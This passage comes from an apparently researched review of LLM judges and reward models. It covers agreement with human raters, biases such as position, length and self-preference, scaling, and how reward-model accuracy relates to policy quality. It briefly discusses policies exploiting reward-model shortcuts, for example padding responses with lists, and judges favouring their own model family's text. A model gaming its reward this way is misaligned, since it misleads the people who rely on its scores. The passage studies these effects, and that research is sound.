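Only part of this gain comes from better weights. A reweighted verdict combines 174 answers about each pair, while the untrained judge gives one, so some of the judge's random error averages out. The regression also always picks a winner, whereas a tie or an unreadable answer from the untrained judge counts as an error. Qwen3.5-4B scored 33.7% on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reweighting raised this to 61.1%, which accounts for about 2.3 points of the model's 5.7-point gain.

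People also seem to agree more about how responses compare on specific attributes than about which response is better overall. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven raters judged 23 of the pairs. Two raters agreed 92% of the time when comparing attributes, but only 62% of the time when making an overall choice. The researchers picked most of these pairs because the models disagreed about them, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

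### Learning what matters from a few labels

A developer with few labels can also let a language model propose the criteria. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 17 candidate measures for each task, such as a rubric for the tone of a product description. They added relevant measures from a library of 48 existing ones, then used a regression on human feedback to pick a few and weight them. About 80 pieces of feedback were enough. The table gives Kendall correlations with human feedback, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The last column shows ModernBERT-large, a small language model fine-tuned to predict the feedback directly.

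| Task | Prompted judge | AutoMetrics | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Chat helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Ryan and colleagues report that their method improved on a prompted judge by at most 33.4%, on product descriptions, though the correlations in their table imply 40%. That dataset has only 100 examples, and the prompted judge's correlation is 0.27 ± 0.13. On travel plans, with 72 examples, the method failed when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, with a correlation of −0.03 against 0.20 for the prompted judge.

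AutoMetrics and the prompted judge used the same 32-billion-parameter model to evaluate text, so differences in that model's size or knowledge can't explain the gains. The gains could come from better criteria and weights, from averaging several scores, or from the library, which includes trained reward models. Small models can also do worse than the prompted judge, as the fine-tuned one in the last column did on every task except code suggestions, where both did poorly.

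How an evaluator weights different qualities may matter less than whether it covers the right ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined ten prompted judges, each scoring one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. A small neural network trained on their scores explained 57.8% of the variance in the target ratings, compared with 49.8% for a plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge. But rescaling the average with a fitted straight line, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged, brought it to 54.4%. Learning how to combine the judges therefore raised the correlation only from about 0.74 to 0.76. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a child and a chief executive, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

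### Coarse scores

Prompted judges reuse a few scores, and the resulting ties lower their agreement with human raters. A developer can recover some of the lost detail from the probabilities the judge assigns to each score. If a judge gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, its most likely score is 4, but its expected score is 4.3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the expected score did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The gains tend to be small. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), averaging several sampled scores typically raised the correlation with human raters by 0.02 to 0.03.

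Training improves agreement much more than switching to expected scores does. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on Qwen3-8B over four benchmarks. Switching to expected scores moved the model's average Pearson correlation with the reference scores from 0.436 to 0.437, and training raised it to 0.670. The first effect was tiny probably partly because the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring, which tends to put almost all the probability on one score.

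Coarse scores also can't explain the reward model's lead on Reddit stories, because the prompted judges in that test chose between two stories without scoring them.

### Position and length

Position bias could explain that lead. A judge that reads two responses together may favor whichever comes first or second, while a scalar reward model avoids this bias by scoring each response separately. Fein and colleagues showed their judges each pair of stories in both orders and averaged the accuracy, so a judge that chooses by position is right in one order and wrong in the other, scoring 50% on that pair. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had chosen by position on 18% of pairs and been right on 78% of the rest, it would have scored the 73% it did, and position bias would account for the whole five-point gap to the reward model. The published accuracies don't show whether the gap comes from position bias or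 a difference in taste.

An 18% rate is plausible. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open model families on responses to 194 prompts, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55% of cases, and in 79% for Gemma 2. Simple random error can't produce a rate above 50%, so these judges were systematically choosing by position. However, they were older, compressed models, and Claude may be much more consistent.

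A judge with a length bias gives length a weight that may or may not match the weight raters give it. The bias increases the judge's agreement with Chatbot Arena votes but reduces its agreement with raters on the length-balanced Reddit stories. Training a reward model on length-balanced pairs does not push it toward this bias.

### Predictable text

A likelihood score reflects raters' preferences only to the extent that people happen to like predictable text. Making the generator larger improves its predictions of text but adds no information about what a particular group of raters wants.

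Predictability still carries some information about quality, because broken text is often improbable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to make good but less predictable stories with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Asking for an improbable story had no measurable effect. Raising the sampling temperature made stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. They also read eight pairs of ordinary stories that differed in predictability, without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is tiny, but such a preference would help explain why likelihood did fairly well on Jiang and colleagues' open-ended requests.

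Nik Khah and Bahreini mainly tested whether a model's preferences as a judge match the way it writes. Training a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable, so the same training might also lead it to favor predictable writing by other models. They tested Zephyr and another 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, at each stage of training, starting with the raw model. At every stage, the model wrote stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. The researchers measured each judge's preference by the probability it gave to "A" or "B" as the next word, which also works on raw models that can't follow instructions.

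Training made the models' stories more predictable, as expected. Surprisal per token, measured with the other family's raw model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But when asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one. The data still can't rule out a shift of up to 2.7 points on a typical pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differ most in predictability.

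Training changed other behaviors more. When asked for the more creative story, trained judges from both families favored longer stories more strongly than the raw models did, and by the end of training their answers depended more on display order. When asked to choose the more "creative" of a story and the same words in random order, both raw models preferred the story at least 88% of the time, but one trained stage of Zephyr picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. Every stage passed this check when asked which story was "better".

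The study covers two small models and never tests a judge on stories from its own model family. It also can't show whether any judge favors predictable writing for its own sake, because the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training and may also have differed in quality.

### Own-family text

A judge may also favor text from models related to it. Awuni and colleagues tested for this by comparing how much support different judges gave the same family's responses. They held the responses fixed because a Qwen judge may support Qwen's responses more than other models' simply because Qwen's are better. They found that a judge's extra support for its own family's responses had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of those responses. With the responses held fixed, a family's own judge gave them 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did, ranging from 3.4 points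 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. On pairs where two human raters had agreed on a verdict, adjusting for that verdict did not reduce the effect.

Much of this may be a preference for familiar text. Judges gave each token of their own family's responses about twice the probability they gave tokens of other responses, and adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Other studies also find some bias after accounting for predictability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs from the quarter a judge found most predictable, where predictability was about equal. Judges still favored their own outputs on a coding benchmark (a ratio of 1.48), but hardly at all on a health benchmark (1.03). In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge tended to prefer the more predictable of two answers (an absolute correlation of 0.3 to 0.4),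 and favored English over Chinese even when the two were equally predictable.

Bias toward responses from its own model family could lower a prompted judge's agreement with Arena votes, where language models wrote all the responses. This bias is irrelevant to the Reddit stories, which people wrote.

### Shared quirks and leakage

A trained evaluator can also learn accidental patterns in its data that have nothing to do with taste. In an extreme case, Cao and colleagues' sample from the benchmark RM-Bench always paired a plain correct response with an elaborate incorrect one. Reweighting raised the judges' average accuracy there from 65% to 94%, because a preference for plain text was enough to find the correct response. Without RM-Bench, the average gain from reweighting falls from 5.5 points to 4.0.

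The 16.5-point gain on MT-Bench is suspect for a different reason. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the training and test pairs shared questions, and probably responses, unless the researchers kept all the pairs for each question in the same set.

The date split in Fein and colleagues' data prevents the simplest kind of leakage, but the training and test stories still come from the same forum and went through the same filters. Upvotes reflect more than a story's quality, and a model trained on them can learn whatever else in the text predicts popularity on that forum. For example, a story might end with a note thanking readers for their votes, which reveals that it was popular. Fein and colleagues describe no filter aimed at such notes. A prompted judge could also use this clue, but it would not have learned it from thousands of examples.

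### What does size still buy?

Comparing reward models from different developers reveals little about the effect of size, because their training data also differ. *RM-R1* (2025) points to scalar reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that beat 20- or 27-billion-parameter ones from the same developers. Models from one family trained on the same data make a better comparison.

Without training on the labels, larger judges agree with them more, but only up to a point. These are the Qwen3.5 models in Cao and colleagues' test:

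| Parameters | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 47.9% |
| 2 billion | 59.3% |
| 4 billion | 63.8% |
| 9 billion | 66.7% |
| 27 billion | 70.8% |
| 122 billion | 69.0% |
| 397 billion | 69.1% |

The two largest models use only 10 and 17 billion parameters per token, so by that measure they are smaller than the 27-billion-parameter model. Cao and colleagues also used the 27-billion-parameter model to screen the pairs, which may have helped it.

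Training on the labels makes size matter less. Fine-tuning cut the gap between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models from 7.0 points to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the gap in average correlation between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B fell from 0.09 before training to 0.04 after their own method and 0.01 after a simpler one. We would expect this if what a small model mostly lacks is knowledge of how raters weigh different qualities, and a large model has already learned more of it.

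The effect of size also depends on the kind of evaluator. On the Reddit stories, Fein and colleagues found that generative reward models that give only a verdict barely improved with size, so a model with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as one several times larger. Those that write out their reasons improved steadily with size but still reached only 74%. For scalar reward models, accuracy at small sizes depended on the model family. *RM-R1* also reports that its reasoning reward models gained more from training at larger sizes, over a range of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

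Size seems to help most with catching errors. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Larger models did better on responses with planted errors and on questions with a definite answer, but size made no consistent difference on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that style had less effect on their models' judgments as the models grew, while some of the test labels favored it. In the weighting example, larger models would judge content more accurately, but their weights would be further from the raters' weights.

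The result may depend on whose labels the model learns from, because the subjective tests recorded the preferences of people other than the StackExchange voters. *Cheems* (2025) trained Chinese reward models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on one preference dataset. Their accuracy on a benchmark built by the same team rose clearly with size.

### A local lead

If a small model leads because it has learned how its raters weigh different qualities, its lead should shrink with other raters or prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one collection of graded responses, using their own method, REAL, and an earlier one, TRACT. They tested it on that collection's benchmark and three others. The table compares it with a model four times as large without this training. The figures are Pearson correlations with reference scores, some of which came from GPT-4 rather than people.

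| Benchmark | 8B, TRACT | 8B, REAL | Untrained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench (same source as training) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| FLASK | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| MT-Bench | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The small model led by about 0.3 on the source it was trained on, but it had no lead on FLASK with either method. On Vicuna Bench it led only with REAL, and by Spearman's correlation it had almost no lead there (0.58 against 0.57). On MT-Bench it stayed well ahead with both methods. So the small model learned some general grading skill, but the rest of what it learned was specific to its training source.

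The reward model for Reddit stories showed a similar drop. Crowd workers agreed with it in only 56% of votes on new stories written by language models.

Wang and colleagues came closest to changing only the source of the labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites, then tested it on Chatbot Arena votes. It agreed with Arena users on 62.8% of pairs after training on StackExchange, 60.2% after Quora and 55.1% after Reddit. The Reddit figure is below the 59.8% that Frick and colleagues got by always picking the longer response. Noisier votes may partly explain Reddit's lower figure. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board gave 62.9%, so narrowing the subject did not reduce agreement.

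## Does a reward model that agrees more with people train a better policy?

A reward model that agrees more with people probably trains a better policy, but the evidence is much weaker than the published correlations suggest. The link is clearest in best-of-*n* sampling. In online reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores new responses at every step, very inaccurate reward models give worse results, but accuracy beyond a moderate level has shown little further benefit. Seven studies from 2024 to 2026 compare the accuracy of reward models with the quality of the resulting output. Only one had people judge the trained policies, and it covered nine reward models.

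### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested which of their benchmark's statistics predict the results of training. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model of 7 to 340 billion parameters. They kept the rest of the procedure the same, so that differences between the nine policies would come from the reward models.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Before training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena. Each reward model scored all the responses, and its highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. Training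 was offline, meaning that no reward model scored the policy's new responses as it changed.

The nine policies then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes, with about 2,000 involving each model. The votes give each model a score, and a 400-point lead over another model means ten-to-one odds of being preferred to it.

| Reward model used for training | Agreement with Arena votes | System-level Spearman | Score of the trained policy |
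|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
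| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy leads the untrained model by 38 points, which means users would prefer it about 55% of the time. Four policies scored below the untrained model, but by less than the margin of error, so training on those four reward models may have had no effect. One of the four, trained on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored 1172. The policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 scored 1204, which is 32 points higher and well beyond the margin of error.

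Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best. The headline correlation is 0.77, but the published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.71 for accuracy over all prompts and 0.79 for coding prompts alone. Spearman and Kendall correlations over whole systems barely predicted them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked systems better than the other eight reward models, but the policy trained with it was among the worst.

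Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy did better because it measures individual choices, while system-level correlations average over thousands of them. This explanation fits the training method, DPO, which learns from choices between two responses to the same prompt.

Tests of correctness also predicted the outcome, though less well than agreement with votes. Mathematics was the most useful single subject. When the researchers adjusted the policies' scores for style, the correlation with agreement fell slightly and the correlation with correctness did not change. This suggests that agreement predicted the outcome partly because it reflected a shared taste in style. Scoring each reward model mainly on its weakest kinds of prompt raised the correlation for accuracy to as much as 0.80. The researchers think this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

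### What nine reward models can establish

A correlation computed from nine points is very imprecise. The usual way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts *r* into a quantity with a roughly normal error:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.77, *z* is 1.02. With nine reward models, the standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back gives an interval for *r* of 0.22 to 0.95, so agreement could predict training results weakly or almost perfectly.

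The uncertainty in this interval comes from having only nine reward models, which differ in size, training data and starting model as well as in agreement with people. More votes would hardly narrow it, because voting error accounts for less than a tenth of the variance among the nine scores.

The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models. Without them, the correlation between overall accuracy and the policies' scores falls from 0.71 to 0.28. It is unclear whether Athene was trained on Arena votes. If it was, that could have raised both its accuracy and its policies' scores, because both were measured with votes from Arena users.

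The contrast between accuracy and system-level correlation is suggestive but not conclusive. A standard test comparing two correlations measured on the same nine models gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. With nine models, a measured correlation near zero is also compatible with a true value as high as 0.6. The headline figure is one of dozens, because the researchers tried seven statistics on seven sets of human-preference data and five more on each of five correctness benchmarks. A high figure picked from so many tends to overstate the true value.

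Frick and colleagues, however, chose popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. Restricting the range of quality in this way weakens correlations, so agreement may predict more when the choice includes bad reward models. The selection also makes it hard to interpret their finding that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores, because the remaining differences in RewardBench scores may mean little.

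### Best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* takes much less compute than training a policy, so researchers can test many more reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 in *RewardBench 2*. For most questions, their benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the correct response to a prompt above three others. The researchers then had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with only supervised training, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard test sets, and recorded how well each reward model's top picks did. The Pearson correlation between the benchmark score and how well those picks did was 0.87.

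With 113 reward models, the 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because Malik and colleagues trained many of the reward models from a few starting models, so the 113 are not independent. But there are enough reward models, and they vary enough in quality, to rule out chance.

However, the result is weak evidence about agreement with people, because the benchmark's labels mostly come from checks on whether a response is correct, follows an instruction or stays on topic, and most of the seven test sets have right answers. Best-of-16 also tests how well a reward model picks good responses, so a high correlation mainly shows that models that do this well on one set of prompts tend to do it well on another.

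In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used synthetic preferences to avoid having to measure human ones. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which made 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the gain in true reward from optimising for the proxy with the gain from optimising for the standard. For example, if optimising for the standard raises the true reward by 2.0 and optimising for the proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy achieves 60% of the possible gain.

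The Spearman correlation between a copy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-*n*. But copies with similar accuracy could achieve very different shares.

A simple model shows why that is surprising. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Pairwise accuracy *a* then determines the correlation *r* between the score and true quality within a prompt:

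$$r=\sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

Under the same assumptions, *r* is also the share of the possible gain that best-of-*n* captures.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

If reward models' errors were only random noise, two models with equal accuracy would always do equally well. Wen and colleagues worked out a similar curve for best-of-*n*, but some of their reward models fell far from it. They conclude that those models' errors were not just random noise.

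They also tested which kinds of preference pair make accuracy more informative. Using only responses from the model being optimised did not reliably help, and it lowered the correlation with best-of-*n* results from 0.75 to 0.64. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66. Matching the subject mattered more. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-*n* results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts.

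Two other benchmarks report positive correlations with best-of-*n* results from much smaller samples. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had scalar reward models choose among five responses and scored the choices on tests of knowledge, helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 labeled the benchmark, and it agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs. Scores on *RMB* predicted the best-of-five results better than scores on RewardBench did, and *RMB*'s best-of-*n* test generally predicted them better than its pairwise test. But *RMB* lists only eight scalar reward models, and with eight, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

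Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, studied simulated counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Reward models chose among 16 replies to a client, and the researchers measured quality with BERTScore, which compares the words of the chosen reply with those of a reference reply. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and this measure was 0.70 (*p* = 0.036) for *PRMB* and 0.63 (*p* = 0.067) for *RewardBench 2*. These *p*-values imply nine reward models. The paper presents the higher correlation as evidence that *PRMB* is the more reliable predictor, but swapping two reward models that stand two places apart in a ranking can close the gap. BERTScore is also a poor measure of counselling quality because a good reply can differ completely in wording from the reference, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

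### Online reinforcement learning

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's results is weaker when the policy trains against the reward model step by step. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.75 for best-of-*n* to 0.61 for PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the early RLHF work. They call the link weak, even though their setup should have favoured a strong one. The reward models shared a starting model and differed only in how many labels were wrong.

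Measuring a reward model's accuracy on the same subject as the policy's results no longer helped either. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results in mathematics. PPO trains one policy on all kinds of prompt together, so a reward model's errors on one subject may affect what the policy learns about another. The most informative pairs contained a middling response and a bad one for best-of-*n*, but a very good response and a middling one for PPO. A policy that has improved a lot seldom writes bad responses, so a reward model's ability to spot them no longer matters much.

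Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used these to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO, and the best policy on all three qualities came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

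This is weak evidence that too much accuracy does harm. The final policies were judged by other reward models, which were only 70% accurate for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test and could easily have missed an improvement. The result could also be due to chance. If accuracy had no effect, the most accurate of ten reward models would train the best policy only one time in ten, and a moderately accurate one would usually come first. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a policy drifted too far from its starting point, and some reward models may have pushed policies to that limit sooner than others.

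Malik and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between best-of-*n* and PPO, because they used the same benchmark and the same starting model for both. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO on 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine test sets. On that average, the starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Some of the worst reward models could be identified by their benchmark scores. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, provided the reward model suited the policy.

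A reward model's match to the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on a different set of prompts from the one used for PPO. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not remove the problem. The same high-scoring reward models still did well at best-of-*n*. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the finished reward model.

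The results may be flat partly because, for each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint, or saved version, from a range of training settings. This is fairer to reward models that need different settings, but it hides any decline later in training. The test sets, which measure skills such as mathematics and coding, may also miss differences that users would notice, and no human raters compared the 17 policies.

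In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that differ from user to user. Each of their 2,830 questions comes with criteria for what that user wants and two responses, one written to meet the criteria and one written to avoid them. They tested six scalar reward models, used each to train Qwen2.5-0.5B by PPO, and had a larger Qwen model judge the policies' responses against the users' criteria.

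| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 69% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-1B | 67% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | 67% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The untrained model scored about 0.14, so two of the PPO policies were clearly worse than the model without training. The least accurate reward model, barely better than guessing, produced the second-best policy. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

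These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark correlates strongly with policy quality. Across six reward models, the PPO correlation is 0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.91, and leaving out InternLM2-1.8B would raise it to 0.90. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are robust because they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. That many pairs make each accuracy precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from correlating only six models.

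The PPO results also look unstable. The policy trained on Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.36 on questions about lifestyle and 0.02 on questions about society. The researchers used no penalty for drift, which may be why some policies collapsed. Another training run could easily change the order of the six policies.

### What survives

The table lists the correlations with 95% intervals from Fisher's formula. The intervals are approximate, particularly for rank correlations in such small samples.

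| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Who or what judged quality | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | Benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-*n* | 10 | Another reward model | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| *PRMB* | Best-of-16 | 9 | Similarity to a reference | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Ma and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 6 | Language model | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
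| Frick and colleagues | Offline training (DPO) | 9 | People | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Wen and colleagues | Online training (PPO) | 10 | Another reward model | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |
| Ma and colleagues | Online training (PPO) | 6 | Language model | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The intervals for Wen and colleagues are too wide because they are calculated as if the data were ten independent points. Treating all 90 pairings as independent would give an interval of 0.46 to 0.73 for PPO, but that is too narrow because each reward model appears in 18 pairings.

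Every correlation in the table is positive, which is some evidence of a real link. But the studies are not fully independent, because several used the same reward models. Five of the seven papers also introduce a benchmark and present the correlation as a reason to use it, so a benchmark that predicted nothing would have been less likely to be published. Only the two papers that don't introduce a benchmark, by Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, stress how poorly accuracy predicts results.

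Both experiments compared InternLM2-7B with its 20-billion-parameter version. The 7B model agreed with Arena users slightly more often and was more accurate on the personalised questions. The policy trained with it was also better both times, leading by 31 Arena points under DPO and scoring 0.33 against 0.08 under PPO. For this pair, agreement with people therefore predicted policy quality better than size did, even though the two experiments used different policies, training methods and judges.

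There is good evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-*n* results when the reward models compared range from poor to excellent and the test prompts resemble those in use. It is much less certain that accuracy can distinguish between several good reward models. For offline training, the evidence comes from one experiment, which makes a positive link likely, but the strength of that link is almost unknown.

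For online reinforcement learning, accuracy is useful mainly for ruling out bad reward models, and InternLM2-1.8B is a counterexample even to that use. Among reasonably accurate reward models, the match between reward model and policy has had a larger measured effect than accuracy. None of the seven studies had people judge policies trained online, so they don't test how well a reward model's agreement with people predicts people's opinion of the policy it trains.

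## Why can reward models with equal agreement train policies so differently?

Reward models with equal agreement can train policies differently because pairwise accuracy shows only which of two responses scored higher, not why or by how much. It is also usually measured on responses that the policy being trained did not write. Experiments show that the reasons behind the scores, the size of the score differences and the source of the responses can each affect training, although almost all of these experiments used another model, not people, to judge the policies. The most consistent finding is that reward models train a policy better when they were trained on responses like the policy's own.

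### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues found that the generative reward model RRM-32B and the prompted judge Qwen3-14B had nearly equal agreement but led to very different training results.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on Arena votes | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
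| Spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Spurious correctness on Arena votes | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each evaluator provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For each prompt, the evaluator compared the policy's response with one another model had written beforehand. The policy earned +1 if its response won and −1 if it lost or ran much longer than the other response. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on tests of science, coding, instruction following and chat kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the evaluator. With RRM-32B, it collapsed.

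Lai and colleagues explain the difference by the evaluators' reasons. They call a verdict spuriously correct if it picks the right response but misses the considerations that made that response better. From this they define two measures:

$$\text{spurious correctness}=\frac{\text{right verdicts with unsound reasons}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{right verdicts with sound reasons}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

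Fidelity is therefore accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's fidelity is 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B's is 44.5%.

One paper gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation and gets two replies, one comforting and one clinical. The evaluator correctly picks the comforting reply, but only because it has a bulleted list, so a policy trained on judgments like this would learn to write lists.

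On a fixed test, a shortcut like this can do as well as real judgment. Suppose that list use and quality are normally distributed across the test responses, with a correlation of 0.59. A reward model that only measures list use then picks the better response 70% of the time, and so does one that measures quality with a certain amount of random noise. But a policy can add lists without improving anything else, which breaks the correlation that made the shortcut work, while the noisy model still rewards better content on average.

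Across the evaluators in the training experiments, accuracy had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average scores, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The published scores reproduce these figures only for a set of seven evaluators that includes RRM-32B. With seven evaluators, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.88 for a correlation of 0.37 and from 0.68 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.95. Most of the gap between accuracy and fidelity comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity, and fidelity's is still higher on every benchmark.

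The measure of soundness depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and graded every evaluator's reasons against them. For HelpSteer3, it merged human annotators' comments. For the other two benchmarks, it explained why the response labeled as preferred should have won. An evaluator that reasons like Gemini 3 Pro may therefore look sounder than it is, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, at 1.6% to 5.6%. People checked its grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's verdicts and mostly agreed with it (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). That supports the grading, but it doesn't test whether the reference reasons were right.

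### Training on reasons

Lai and colleagues' training method, R-Align, rewards a verdict only when it is right and its reasons match the reference. The table compares R-Align with training on verdicts alone. Accuracy and fidelity are measured on HelpSteer3, and the last three columns describe the policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Average of eight tests | Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
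|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | 53.9 | 26.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 | 46.6 | 64.8 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
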